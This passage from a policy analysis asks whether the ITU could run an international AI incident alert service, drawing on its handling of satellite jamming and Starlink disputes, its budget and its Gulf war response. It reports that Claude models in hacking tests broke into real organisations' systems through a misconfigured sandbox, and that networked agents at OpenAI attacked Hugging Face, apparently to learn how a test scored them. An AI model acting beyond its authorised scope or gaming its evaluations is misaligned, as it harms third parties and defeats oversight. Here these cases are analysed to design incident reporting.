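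Interference with satellite navigation is more dangerous because aircraft and ships rely on it. The Board has dealt with signals reaching the Baltic states and Finland at five consecutive meetings:

| Meeting | What the Board recorded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Measurements placed the source in Russia | Urged Russia to respond promptly and stop the interference |
| July 2025 | The affected area had grown, and Russia was jamming deliberately to protect its infrastructure | Strongly urged Russia to stop, and rejected war as an excuse for endangering other countries |
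| November 2025 | The interference persisted | Urged Russia again and asked the Bureau to help arrange meetings |
| March 2026 | Latvia had received no reply, but Lithuania and Russia had met that month | Strongly urged Russia to solve the cases immediately |
| July 2026 | Lithuania was still detecting jamming and spoofing and had received no reply | Urged Russia to reply and prevent further interference |

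Support from other UN agencies didn't change this. In March 2025 the heads of the ITU, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Maritime Organization asked governments to protect navigation signals, in a statement summarised in IALA's *ITU ICAO IMO Joint Statement*. The problem has also spread to mobile phone networks near the border with Kaliningrad. In July 2026 the Board told the Bureau to report back at the Board's meeting of October 26–30. A few days after that meeting, RNTF's *GPS jamming hits almost all of NATO’s eastern flank in one day* (2026), a repost from a defence blog, described perhaps even more widespread jamming. The source is weak, but nothing in it suggests that Russia had complied.

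### Iran's complaint about Starlink

Iran's other dispute is about unlicensed use of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. People have smuggled Starlink terminals into Iran, where the government censors the internet. The Regulations require a licence from the country where a transmitter operates, and Iran has never granted one for Starlink. A conference resolution also requires the government that registered the satellites to help stop unauthorised use as far as it can. Norway registered the satellites concerned, and the filing named the United States as an associated country.

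Iran first brought the complaint to the Board in March 2023, and the Board asked for evidence. Iran then tested a terminal on its own territory and showed that it could connect to the internet abroad. On October 27, 2023, the Board asked Norway and the United States to disable the terminals immediately, de Selding reports in *International regulators ask US, Norway to 'immediately disable' Starlink service in Iran*.

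According to de Selding's *US, Norway duck issue of illicit Starlink use in Iran*, Norway and the United States replied that SpaceX had not authorised the use of Starlink terminals in Iran and that Iran's own government might be using them. They also said that SpaceX had no practical way to check the location of every terminal. SpaceX disabled the terminals that Iran had identified, but others kept working.

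The Board didn't accept that SpaceX could do no more. Users in Iran saw a warning in English and Persian, which suggested the system could detect their location. SpaceX had also shut down terminals by location in other countries, including more than 2,500 in one area, according to the ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services*. In November 2024 the Board decided SpaceX didn't have to track every terminal, but had to act once a country reported unauthorised use. Iran didn't have to locate the terminals first.

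The dispute then shifted to the Board's authority. The United States disagreed with the Board's reading of the rules, and Norway refused to enforce the Board's decisions unless explicitly required to. In March 2026 the Board found that Norway was breaking the rules but conceded that it had no power to suspend the satellites' frequencies. It also asked the United States to comply, noting that the United States had registered other satellites that support Starlink. By then the United States was arguing that the Board had exceeded its mandate.

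Neither country replied in July. Iran asked again for a suspension, and the Board repeated that it couldn't order one. After more than three years without progress, the Board plans to raise the difficulties at the 2027 conference.

The Board's legal reasoning is fairly convincing, but the result would help a government that censors the internet. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) describes a letter that Iran's ambassador wrote in January after a wave of protests. The ambassador cited the Board's decisions and asked the ITU to stop Starlink transmissions, which "terrorist groups" had allegedly used to coordinate sabotage. Under an AI alert system modelled on these rules, a government could try to shut down a foreign chatbot by reporting that it helped protesters. The rules would have to exclude such reports explicitly.

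### When reporting works

Jordan's complaint about Israel had a better outcome. In late 2024 Jordan reported interference with satellite navigation coming from west of its borders, and Egypt made a similar complaint. Israel said in March 2025 that it had found no matching source on its territory. The Board told the Bureau to bring the three governments together, and they met that July. Israel then promised to transmit only during an imminent, verifiable threat to life or critical infrastructure, and for no more than 15 minutes. By November the Board had heard of no further complaints and considered the cases resolved.

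The United Kingdom had reported interference on 15,295 kHz, a shortwave frequency that carries the BBC's English broadcasts. China monitored the frequency and sent the Board detailed results showing only the BBC's signal. The United Kingdom checked it daily from March 26, 2026, and also found no interference. The Board thanked both governments without saying who had caused the interference. Resolving a problem without requiring anyone to admit fault is probably useful when neither side wants to lose face.

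In both disputes the governments shared rules and technical terms, and had a duty to cooperate. The Board's public record also puts some pressure on them. The United States and Norway objected when the Board prepared to publish the Starlink case on a separate web page, so they evidently cared about the publicity.

### What happens when a government refuses

A government can deny responsibility, ignore the letters, or acknowledge them and do nothing. The ITU cannot inspect the government's transmitters or fine it. Interference can persist even between countries that are not hostile to each other. Italy, for example, has failed for years to stop its FM stations interfering with those of its neighbours. The dispute appears in the ITU's *Summary of Decisions of the 100th Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2025), and in July 2026 the Board said it was deeply disappointed by the lack of progress.

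The Board can, however, cancel a country's satellite frequency registrations. Registration gives the frequencies international protection, but the country must use them. When China didn't answer three requests for evidence that its BLMIT-1 satellite network was operating, the Board ordered the Bureau in July 2026 to delete the network's frequencies from the international register. The Board could do this because the ITU controls the register. Russia loses nothing comparable by ignoring a complaint about jamming. AI developers don't need an ITU registration for their models, so an alert body at the ITU would have nothing similar to withdraw.

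Delay makes a refusal easier. The Board met for five days in November 2025, in March 2026 and from June 29 to July 3, with gaps of 129 and 94 days between meetings. It takes note of late documents for information only, so a government that misses the deadline may have to wait until the next meeting for a full discussion.

### How much carries over to AI?

The procedure has an equivalent for most stages of an AI incident, but several of the equivalents don't exist yet.

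| Element | Radio interference | AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | One treaty definition based on the effect | Several conflicting definitions |
| Detection | Anyone with a suitable receiver in range | Often only the developer, sometimes the victims |
| Source | Engineers can often locate the transmitter from outside | Investigators usually need logs from private servers |
| Responsible government | The transmitter's host country or the country that registered the satellite | Possibly those of the developer, the user and the data centre |
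| Report | One standard form | No common emergency form |
| Reply | Duty to acknowledge and investigate | No general international duty |
| Independent check | Other countries' monitoring stations | AI safety institutes, if they have access |
| Public finding | RRB | No equivalent body |
| Penalty for refusing | Mainly publicity | None |

The most important difference is that affected countries and outsiders can gather evidence of radio interference themselves. Lithuania can detect jamming with its own receivers, and outsiders can sometimes identify the source even when it is in space. Goward (2026), in *Russia Has Been Jamming GPS from Space Since 2019*, describes how researchers at the University of Texas and Stanford University identified the satellites behind a powerful source of GPS interference. The work took time, but it didn't require access to Russian records.

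Nobody outside a developer's network could detect the theft of model weights in this way, and the biological weapon made offline gives off no signal. The freight company's agent is a partial exception because the hospital and the port could compare their logs, but the logs probably wouldn't show which model the agent used or whether a person was directing it. Network addresses are also weaker evidence of location than radio bearings, since the agent could send its traffic through computers in other countries.

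The Starlink case is a closer match for AI because a private company had the crucial information. The Board based the duty to act on the report and did not demand full proof from Iran. An alert body could adopt the same rule. Once the port reported a suspicious agent, the likely developer's government would have to ask the developer to check its logs. But the rule would need explicit wording, since Norway and the United States resisted a duty that the Board had partly inferred. It would also have to name one responsible government in advance. In the third year of the dispute, the Board was still working out how to divide responsibility between Norway and the United States.

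Reciprocity is also weaker for AI. Nearly every country sends and receives radio signals, but only a few have companies that build frontier AI. Zambia could offer the United States little in return for information about an American model. The United States and China have more reason to cooperate, because an AI agent from either country could damage the other. But Russia's jamming shows that a government may break a reciprocal rule when it sees a large enough military advantage.

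The duty to acknowledge a report without accepting blame would work well for AI alerts. A government could confirm within an hour that it had received a question about one of its developers, and investigate afterwards. The alert body would also need a rule for governments that don't reply. In 2026, Iran's usual comments on other countries' frequency filings stopped arriving, so from February 28 the Bureau treated any filing that might affect Iran as if Iran had objected. Similarly, if a developer's government didn't answer within a few hours, the alert body could send an alert that labelled the AI's role as unconfirmed.

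A panel like the RRB would be more useful after the emergency, when it could examine the logs, decide whether any government had failed to answer, and publish its findings. Hospitals and ports shouldn't have to wait for that decision to receive the alert.

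## Could the ITU judge a frontier AI incident?

The ITU could not judge a serious frontier AI incident by itself. Its radio staff can read an interference report and tell whether the measurements make sense, but its AI staff mostly run events, training and standards work, and they have no right to see developers' models or logs. The ITU could still host an alert service if someone else judged the incidents, but countries without AI experts would then depend on the opinions of other governments and companies.

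### What an assessor needs

An assessor needs records of what the AI system did and what its users told it to do. In the freight company's case, the port's logs would probably not be enough. If the agent runs on the developer's servers, the developer's records are usually enough. They may also include the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working out its next step.

Specialists can rarely tell from records alone why a model misbehaved. To find out, they rerun the model under slightly different conditions and compare the results, which requires access to the model, a secure place to run it and a lot of computing power. They also need expertise that fits the incident. For example, a biologist can judge whether instructions for a pathogen would work, and a security engineer can rule out ordinary malware or a badly configured server.

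An alert body would also need vetted staff, secure storage and firm rules about who can see the evidence, because it could help other attackers and may contain patients' data.

### The ITU's AI staff and standards

None of the AI work described in the ITU's March 2026 report to the Council involves testing frontier models for dangerous behaviour. The Secretariat took stock of its AI work in 2025, and the report lists more than 100 activities and over 40 staff who act as "AI curators". The activities include school robotics clubs, a farming advice service in Lesotho and a course on AI governance that drew participants from 33 countries. The more technical work includes an open generative AI system for public services, which the ITU coordinates and outside contributors help to build. An academic advisory group is also preparing a report that will partly cover artificial general intelligence.

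The same report counts over 470 AI standards and related publications, finished or in development. This is weak evidence of what the Secretariat knows, because experts from member governments and companies write most ITU standards. The multimedia study group accounts for more than 150 AI-related standards, on subjects such as image compression. Other standards cover AI in phone networks, speech quality, smart cities and the environmental impact of AI.

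Two study groups have work that comes closer to AI incidents. One has a new standard on methods and metrics for monitoring machine learning. The other, which handles security, is drafting standards on threats to AI agents and on how to establish trust in them and manage their identities. The report mentions no standard for testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon, copy itself without permission or resist being shut down.

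### What the new money pays for

The Secretariat asked the Council for additional AI funding and in May 2026 received one million Swiss francs for 2026 and 2027. The money comes from savings of 11.44 million francs in the previous year's budget. At 500,000 francs a year, it equals about 0.3% of the ITU's regular budget, which was 164.3 million francs in 2025.

It will pay for 18 consultants and short-term staff. According to the ITU's *Allocations of savings achieved in 2025 budget implementation* (2026), they will handle media work, look for sponsors, recruit members, maintain the programme's online network and the database of AI standards, and support training and competitions. The average is about 56,000 francs a person for the whole period, which is too little to hire many specialists in frontier AI.

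The Council gave one million francs to clear a backlog of satellite applications, the same amount as the new AI allocation. That sum covers only two and a half engineers, who may need up to a year of training before they are fully productive, according to the ITU's *Report by the Chair of the Standing Committee on Administration and Management* (2026). People who can test frontier models are unlikely to cost less. Keeping one on duty at all times would take at least five, so even a small team would cost more than the new AI allocation.

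Councillors disagreed about whether to pay for AI work at all. Several backed the allocation because it would strengthen the ITU's position as a leader on AI within the UN. One asked why the programme needed the money when outside contributions were supposed to fund it, and the Deputy Secretary-General replied that it would cover gaps between sponsorship payments. In a separate debate on the 2028–2031 budget, several councillors thought a dedicated AI fund premature, and others doubted that voluntary funding could sustain the ITU's ambitions. The ITU Council's resolution also told the Secretary-General to report to the Doha conference on how to sustain AI for Good.

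Sponsorship would be a poor way to pay for an office that might have to contradict a sponsor about a dangerous model, though it is reasonable for a summit. The ITU (2026) lists 20,000 francs in sponsorship from Innovate Australia for the 2025 summit.

### The Anthropic incidents

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. Each model was given a fictional target and told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic reported three incidents on July 30, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and said the test environment belonged to Irregular, an outside evaluation company.

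In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, Anthropic's staff found a set of test runs that the earlier search had missed. The set included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and used software to select 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. It found no further incidents as severe as the four.

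Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that the systems they were attacking were simulated. By September it had concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. It now blames the models' tendency to explain away evidence that the internet was real and their willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

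Anthropic reached this view by experimenting on the models. In the case that worried it most, involving Claude Mythos 5, researchers showed fresh copies of the model the evidence it had seen, piece by piece. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. When the researchers replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It abandoned its original plan only when the evidence was unambiguous.

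Anthropic considers the incidents serious but limited. It concluded that each model worked alone, kept to the exercise it had been given and did not try to hide what it was doing. The company says it has notified everyone affected.

An alert body would have had to answer at least these questions:

| Question | Who could answer | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Did an AI model or a person enter the systems? | Anthropic | Records of the test runs |
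| Had anyone told the model to attack real targets? | Anthropic and Irregular | The instructions and the test set-up |
| Could it still be happening? | Anthropic and Irregular | Control of the test environment |
| Which organisations were affected, and in which countries? | Anthropic, then the organisations | Test records and the organisations' own logs |
| Had it happened before? | Anthropic | Records of all comparable runs |
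| Why did the models carry on? | Anthropic, or METR if given access | The models and their internal activity |
| Would other Claude models do the same? | Anthropic and national institutes | New tests of those models |
| Should other countries receive an alert? | Nobody has this job | Answers to the other questions and agreed criteria |

The ITU could not have answered any of these questions with its own staff and records, but it would not have needed all the answers before warning anyone. The runs had ended by July 30, so there was no emergency left to announce. The ITU could still have promptly advised other AI companies and their testing partners to check that their own test environments were closed off. That advice would have been equally sound under the July explanation and the September one.

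A run that was still active would have required harder judgements. Hospitals and companies would want to know whether the operator could stop the model by telling it to. Anthropic tested something similar, and an outside body could not have guessed the result from the logs. When Anthropic reminded Claude Mythos 5 which systems were part of the exercise, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more steps since.

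The case also shows that outsiders learn little about an incident until the developer looks for it. Anthropic did not notice the January incident for about seven months, although the company had every record of it. An alert body with excellent experts would have been just as unaware.

### Where the expertise is now

Developers know their own models best, but they have an interest in how others see an incident. Anthropic's assessment is unusually frank, and the company published the record of the Claude Mythos 5 run so outsiders could check its analysis. But Anthropic chose which experiments to run and decided how severe the results were. It has agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to employees and confidential information.

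METR had already done similar work at OpenAI. It spent six unpaid days on site and published the results in August, according to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary by the Italian technology company noze. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were apparently trying to learn how a test was scoring them. METR found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, so an assessor who read the developer's logs without checking them could have been misled.

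Independent evaluators sometimes disagree with developers. In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that one of its models would commit sabotage (METR, 2026). In May, it reviewed another Anthropic report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. After seeing confidential material, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its argument. But evaluators like METR see such material because developers agree to show it to them, and a developer in the middle of an embarrassing incident might refuse.

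Government institutes can test models themselves. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had its own records of the incident and did not have to wait for the developer to report it. This is a considerable advantage, but only for models the institute is already testing.

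| | Access to evidence | Example from 2026 | Main weakness as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | All their own records and models | Anthropic's search of 481 million records | Assess their own products |
| Independent evaluators | Whatever the developer agrees to share | METR's six days at OpenAI | Depend on the developer's consent |
| Government institutes | Their own tests, and models that developers provide | The UK institute's report on Claude Mythos 5 | Answer to one government |
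| ITU | None by right | No comparable work | Has no team that tests frontier models |

### Calling on a roster of experts

Supporters of the ITU could reply that it does not need such a team. The WHO convenes outside experts from a standing roster when it has to decide whether an outbreak is an international emergency, and the ITU could do the same for AI. Governments, institutes and evaluators would nominate experts in advance. When a report arrived, the ITU would ask three or four of them for an opinion.

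A roster of experts would cost much less than a permanent team, and the experts would keep their skills up to date in their normal jobs. But they would have no more right to a developer's records than the ITU has. METR had to negotiate access for its work at both companies, and its investigations took days or weeks. A roster would need confidentiality agreements with the main developers before any emergency, and no one could force a developer to sign.

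Choosing the experts would also be difficult. Many of the best-qualified people work for the developers or for institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom. Members of the Radio Regulations Board stay out of decisions that directly concern their own countries. If an incident involved an American model, the same rule might exclude most of the people who had tested it. China would be unlikely to accept a panel of Americans judging a Chinese model. A better rule might let such experts give evidence but not decide.

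The roster would work best if the ITU asked its experts only whether a report was plausible and what operators should disconnect in the meantime. The experts might be able to answer within an hour or two, and they could investigate the cause later.

The UN's scientific panel on AI, which reports once a year, is a less suitable judge. Individual members could join a roster, but the panel would have to change greatly to rule on an incident overnight.

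### Passing on reports unjudged

The ITU could also leave the decision to governments and forward whatever they send. Nuclear accident reporting works in roughly this way. Under a 1986 treaty, a country that has an accident with possible effects abroad must report it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency passes the information on to other countries. The ITU would check that the sender was genuine and the form complete, but not whether the sender was right about the AI system.

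The ITU could run this arrangement sooner than the other two, because it needs a secure channel and duty staff but no AI researchers. Governments that want the ITU kept out of AI governance would also have less reason to object to it. It might fit one of the priorities agreed in Doha: *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists support for emergency and disaster systems "for all hazards".

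The disadvantage is that every recipient has to judge each warning itself. The United Kingdom could ask its own institute about a warning from another government, but Zambia has no obvious body to ask. A government could also send a false or exaggerated report about a rival's AI company, and the ITU would deliver it to everyone. And if the ITU only forwarded messages, it might miss the link between the hospital's report and the port's.

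Some of this can be fixed without making the ITU a judge. Its staff could compare incoming reports for shared technical traces, which is ordinary cybersecurity work, and ask the governments concerned to talk to each other. Each message could also state who had assessed the claim. A message about the freight company's agent might state that the port's government suspects an AI agent, that the likely developer has not yet replied, and that two named institutes find the report credible. An official in Zambia could use that information to decide whether to cut the hospital's link to the supplier, without knowing how to test the model.

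## How fast can the ITU act in an emergency?

The ITU could probably send an AI alert within an hour or two if its Member States had already given it the authority, staff and money. They haven't, and setting up the service could take from about six months to five years. Most of that time would be spent getting governments to agree, and the ITU schedules few meetings where they can do it.

### When could a service start?

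The next Plenipotentiary Conference is due in India in 2030. The Doha conference has already approved the strategic and financial plans for 2028–2031, and an alert service would have to fit within them. If the conference in India adopted a resolution, staff could start work in 2031, but the first financial plan written to include the service would begin in January 2032.

Governments could meet earlier by holding an extraordinary Plenipotentiary Conference on a limited agenda. According to the *Collection of the basic texts of the International Telecommunication Union* (2023), two-thirds of Member States, or 130 of 194, must request the conference or approve a proposal for one from the Council. Two-thirds would probably agree only after an AI emergency had done serious damage.

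The Council is a better prospect because it meets every year. It approved the current two-year budget in June 2025 (ITU, 2025), so it should consider the 2028–2029 budget at its 2027 session. Supporters who missed that session would have to wait for the budget that starts in January 2030 or persuade the Council to take money from something else. The Council also approves a yearly operational plan. The 2027 plan has five themes, including satellite orbits and international numbering, but none is about AI incidents (ITU, 2026).

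The Council can hold a special session if a majority of its members (25 of 48) ask for one. It normally makes decisions only while in session, but it can agree during a session to settle a particular question later by correspondence.

Another clause of the Convention could help with the unclear mandate. If a majority of all Member States agree, the Council may provisionally resolve questions that the treaties don't cover and that cannot wait for the next conference. AI alerts fit that description fairly well, although opponents would argue that AI incidents are outside the ITU's remit. Supporters would need 98 governments to agree. In some other consultations, the ITU calculates the majority only from countries that reply, but the Convention does not extend that rule to this one.

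A donor government or foundation could move faster than any of these bodies by paying for a small trial in which the Secretariat only passes on other authorities' alerts. The table's rough estimates for each route assume that the revised Resolution 214 permits the work, and include several months for hiring staff and testing the contact list.

| Route | What has to happen | Earliest realistic start |
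|---|---|---|
| Voluntary fund | A donor pays for a trial and the Secretary-General accepts | Mid-2027 |
| Special Council session | 25 Council members ask for it, and the Council finds the money | Mid-2027 |
| Ordinary Council session | The Council puts the service in the 2028–2029 budget | January 2028 |
| Provisional mandate | The Council acts with the agreement of 98 Member States | Early 2028 |
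| Extraordinary Plenipotentiary Conference | 130 Member States agree to hold it | Late 2028 |
| Ordinary Plenipotentiary Conference | Governments adopt a resolution in India | 2031, or January 2032 with its own place in the financial plan |

A treaty amendment would take longer still, because countries would have to ratify it.

### Who would pay?

A lack of money could delay the service even after governments had approved it. The 2026–2027 budget requires cuts of 6 million Swiss francs. According to the ITU, the Secretariat had saved half of that by May 2026 through fewer short-term contracts and less travel. The ITU's fund for development projects had about 2 million francs available, but it mainly helps poorer countries build networks.

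Member States choose how much they contribute to the ITU. They announce the amount at the Plenipotentiary Conference, and the larger contributors can't normally reduce it by more than 15% at a time. A government can also stop paying, and it keeps its vote until it owes as much as its contributions for the previous two years. A government that resented an alert about one of its AI companies could therefore withhold its money for about two years before it lost its vote.

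Voluntary funds avoid this problem but can be slow to fill. In 2024 the Council adopted a resolution on rebuilding Palestinian telecommunications that called for a dedicated fund and a donor pledging meeting. By May 2026 the ITU had postponed that meeting until later in the year because of the situation in the region. An AI alert service might attract donors more easily, since wealthy countries would also benefit. But a service that relied on one donor would repeat a weakness of the ITU's partnership with IMPACT.

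### What the Secretary-General can do alone

The Secretary-General is the ITU's legal representative and answers to the Council for administration and finance. The treaties do not appear to explicitly authorize this official to warn governments of danger, but they don't forbid it. The ITU announced its 2012 warning about Flame, apparently without a Council vote.

The Secretary-General normally consults the Coordination Committee, which also includes the Deputy Secretary-General and the directors of the three Bureaux. The committee's subjects include external relations and public information, which would probably cover an alert. Under Article 6 of the Convention, the Secretary-General may act without a majority in the committee in exceptional circumstances, when a matter is urgent and can't wait for the next Council session. The Secretary-General must then promptly explain the decision in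 writing to the Council's members and include any written objections from the committee.

This clause probably gives the ITU enough authority to forward an urgent warning from a government. It is a weaker basis for declaring that an AI agent has escaped control, because it covers how the ITU makes decisions and does not add AI to the ITU's purposes.

Nobody outside the ITU can legally order its Secretary-General to send or withhold an alert. The ITU Constitution forbids officials to accept instructions from any government or other outside authority, which would include the UN Secretary-General. The Council can overrule the ITU Secretary-General, but it would take days or weeks to meet, and by then governments would have read the alert. The greater risk is that a cautious Secretary-General would delay an alert for fear of what governments might do afterwards, since they control the budget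 and decide whether the Secretary-General gets a second term.

A more immediate problem is that the ITU does not appear to have staff on duty day and night to receive emergency reports. Rescue services can search its database of ships' radio identities at any hour, but it can't assess a report. If the port reported the freight company's agent at 03:00 on a Saturday, the message might wait more than two days, until Monday morning.

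The Secretary-General could begin by asking a few managers to take turns carrying an emergency phone. A permanent night shift would involve the Council, which approves the staff regulations, gives guidelines on staffing levels and decides on major changes to the Secretariat's structure. The Deputy Secretary-General can stand in for an absent Secretary-General, so the absence would not have to delay an alert.

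Translation could also cause delay. The ITU has six official languages, and in August 2026 it took five days to publish a short, urgent Council report in the five languages other than the original. The ITU now has a machine translation tool trained on its own documents. An alert service could write the most important instructions in all six languages beforehand and use the tool to translate the details.

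### The Gulf crisis

The war that began on February 28, 2026 tested the ITU in its own field, telecommunications. The United States and Israel struck Iran, which then attacked infrastructure across the Gulf. On March 4, Capacity (2026), a trade publication, reported Amazon's statement that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain.

The UAE described the wider damage in a letter to the Secretary-General, which the Secretariat circulated as the ITU's *Damage to civilian infrastructure in the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It lists strikes on data centres, satellite facilities and a station where an undersea cable comes ashore. Cloud services had failed in several countries. The UAE also warned that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz threatened 17 cable systems that carry about 30% of internet traffic between continents.

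| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first strikes |
|---|---|---|
| February 28 | Drones hit data centres in the UAE | 0 |
| March 11 | The UN Security Council condemns Iran's attacks | 11 |
| March 18 | The International Maritime Organization's Council condemns attacks on shipping | 18 |
| March 25 | The UN Human Rights Council adopts a resolution | 25 |
| April 14 | Gulf states and Jordan submit a proposal to the ITU Council | 45 |
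| April 22 | The UAE writes to the Secretary-General | 53 |
| April 24 | The Secretariat circulates the letter | 55 |
| April 28 | The ITU Council opens its annual session | 59 |
| May 1 | The ITU Council adopts Resolution 1436 | 62 |
| October 7 | The Secretariat dates its interim damage report | 221 |

Much of the delay before May was not the Secretariat's fault. The Gulf states took more than six weeks to submit their proposal, and they waited for the ordinary session when they could have sought a special one in March. Once the ordinary session opened, they had a resolution within four days. The maritime agency is a fairer comparison than the Security Council, whose job is to respond to wars at short notice. The agency's governing body acted more than six weeks before the ITU's did.

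The letter is the best evidence of how quickly the Secretariat can pass something on. Two days is reasonable for a diplomatic document but much too slow for an AI alert. The letter also shows what an alert body might receive. It mixes dated facts with accusations against Iran, reports from commercial security companies, legal arguments and a promise of a later technical assessment. The section on cyberattacks, which describes more than 60 active hacking groups and some of their methods, could have helped other countries defend themselves in early March. By late April, most security teams probably already knew this information.

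The ITU's *Resolution 1436* (2026) condemned the attacks and told the directors of the three Bureaux to monitor them, assess the damage and report regularly. It also instructed the Secretary-General to produce a damage assessment for the Council's final meeting on November 7 and for the Doha conference. The Gulf states had assured the Council that the ITU could begin this work with the money it had. An interim report followed about five months after the vote, which may be fast enough for planning repairs but would be too slow for a warning.

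### What consensus does to a decision

The Council can vote, but its members prefer consensus. They adopted Resolution 1436 by consensus even though it blamed Iran by name. Iran's *Proposal for the adoption of a new ITU Council resolution* (2026) asked for help rebuilding its own broadcasting and telecommunications. The New Arab's *UN to assess Iranian attacks on Middle East telecoms* (2026) reports that the Council took no decision on the proposal because members could not agree.

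In a statement published by the Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), Iran's representative had argued that the country's request was purely technical, condemned nobody and left political judgements to the Security Council. Regardless of Iran's conduct, engineers could have assessed damage in both places by the same methods. A Council that decided on AI alerts case by case would probably treat them in a similar way, approving a warning about an unpopular government's AI company more easily than a request for help from that government.

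The need for consensus delays less urgent matters too. A Council working group could not agree on how to charge for processing satellite applications because its members interpreted an earlier resolution differently, so it recommended sending the question to the Plenipotentiary Conference. Such a delay may be tolerable for fees, but an emergency alert would need a rule that lets someone act while governments still disagree.

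### The decision about Doha

The war also put the Plenipotentiary Conference in doubt, since Qatar was due to host it from November 9. In the spring, the Secretariat promised the Council it would assess the situation around July 9, four months before the conference. On July 31 the Council's chair, Nigeria's communications minister Bosun Tijani, called a three-hour special session for August 25. Tijani (2026) wrote in *Convening of an Extraordinary session of the Council* that the Secretary-General requested it after questions from "a number of Member States". The Convention requires a request from a majority of Council members, so the ITU may be more flexible in practice than its rules suggest.

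The Secretariat published its options in English on August 14. Keeping the conference in Doha would preserve the timetable but might reduce attendance. Moving it to Geneva in January 2027 would be more predictable but would cost an extra 1.51 million francs. The RCC, a regional group of mostly post-Soviet communications administrations, reports in *ITU Council Holds Extraordinary Session* (2026) that about 30 councillors supported Doha.

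The Council kept the conference in Doha but authorised the Secretary-General to cancel it there if holding it became unsafe or impossible. She would have to act "in close coordination with the Council" and consider the advice of the UN's security department. If she cancelled, the conference would be held in Geneva from January 11 to 29 instead. She didn't need to use this power. Qatar signed the host agreement in early October, according to The Peninsula's *Qatar, ITU sign agreement to host International Plenipotentiary Conference 2026 in Doha* (2026), and the conference opened on schedule.

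The Council took 25 days just to meet, but its decision is a useful precedent for AI alerts. Councillors agreed on a trigger, an outside adviser and a course of action, then let one official decide when to act. They did so even though a mistake could have disrupted a conference of nearly every government in the world.

### How the IAEA and the WHO do it

The treaties of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the World Health Organization (WHO) set out in advance who must report an emergency and who may act, so neither agency needs to ask its members for permission during one. These advance rules are the main difference from the ITU.

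| | IAEA | WHO | ITU, for AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' duty to report | At once, if a nuclear accident may release significant radiation into another country | Within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international health emergency | None |
| Questions about unreported events | It can ask, but its early-notification treaty sets no deadline for an answer | Governments owe a first reply within 24 hours | It can ask, but nobody has to answer |
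| Who decides | Nobody needs to, because the agency must pass on each notification | The Director-General, after hearing an expert committee | No official has an explicit power |
| Contacts | Available continuously in each country and at the agency | Available at all times in each country and at the WHO | No dedicated contacts |

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident also shows how quickly governments can create a system when they are frightened enough. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986. Governments adopted the convention that September, and it took effect on October 27, six months after the explosion. If a major AI emergency frightened governments as much, the dates for an ITU service could be far too pessimistic. But a treaty adopted this way would come too late for the emergency that prompted it, as the nuclear convention did for Chernobyl.

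A country may fail to report an incident even when it has a duty to. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium in the air, so it was clear that there had been a release even though no country accepted responsibility for it.

The WHO's Director-General has more discretion than an ITU Secretary-General who waits for consensus would have. Under the International Health Regulations, the Director-General consults the affected country and a committee of experts but makes the final decision. In July 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared the spread of mpox an international emergency even though nine members of the committee opposed doing so and six supported it.

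Even an official with clear authority to declare an emergency may be slow to do so. The WHO reported the Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014 but didn't declare an international emergency until August 8. Officials may hesitate because a declaration can damage a country's trade and travel. An AI alert body should therefore be able to send a cautious early notice without first declaring an emergency.

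### What a standing delegation would need

The ITU lacks a right to receive reports, a right to timely answers and an explicit power to warn governments before it is certain of the facts. Member States could supply the last of these through a standing delegation, a decision that authorises the Secretary-General in advance to send alerts of a certain kind. To work at 03:00 on a Saturday, it would need to include at least these terms:

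1. **Trigger.** The Secretary-General may send an alert after a credible report, from a government, a recognised AI safety institute or a developer, of an AI incident that threatens serious harm in more than one country. Nobody has to prove first that AI is the cause.
2. **Deputies.** If the Secretary-General is unavailable, the Deputy Secretary-General or a named duty officer may decide.
3. **Consultation.** The Secretariat asks the governments most directly concerned for comments but waits no more than an hour, and none of them can block the alert.
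4. **Content.** The alert names the source of the claim and whoever has assessed it, separates facts from suspicions and recommends precautions. The ITU makes no finding of its own about the AI system.
5. **Corrections.** The same officials may update or withdraw the alert at any time.
6. **Review.** The Secretary-General explains the decision to the Council in writing within 24 hours, and the Council discusses it at its next session.
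7. **Resources.** The Council pays for staff at all hours and sets an amount that the Secretary-General may spend in an emergency without further approval.

The phrase "in close coordination with the Council" from the Doha decision should not appear, because in an emergency an official might take it to mean phoning 48 governments before acting. The phrase was harmless when the Secretary-General had weeks to decide.

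The Council could adopt these terms in 2027 for a service that passes on other authorities' warnings. The Council acts within powers delegated by the Plenipotentiary Conference, so it could not authorise the Secretary-General to judge AI systems unless the conference had given it that authority. Requiring governments to report incidents and answer questions would still need a treaty.

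## Why do Western governments distrust the ITU?

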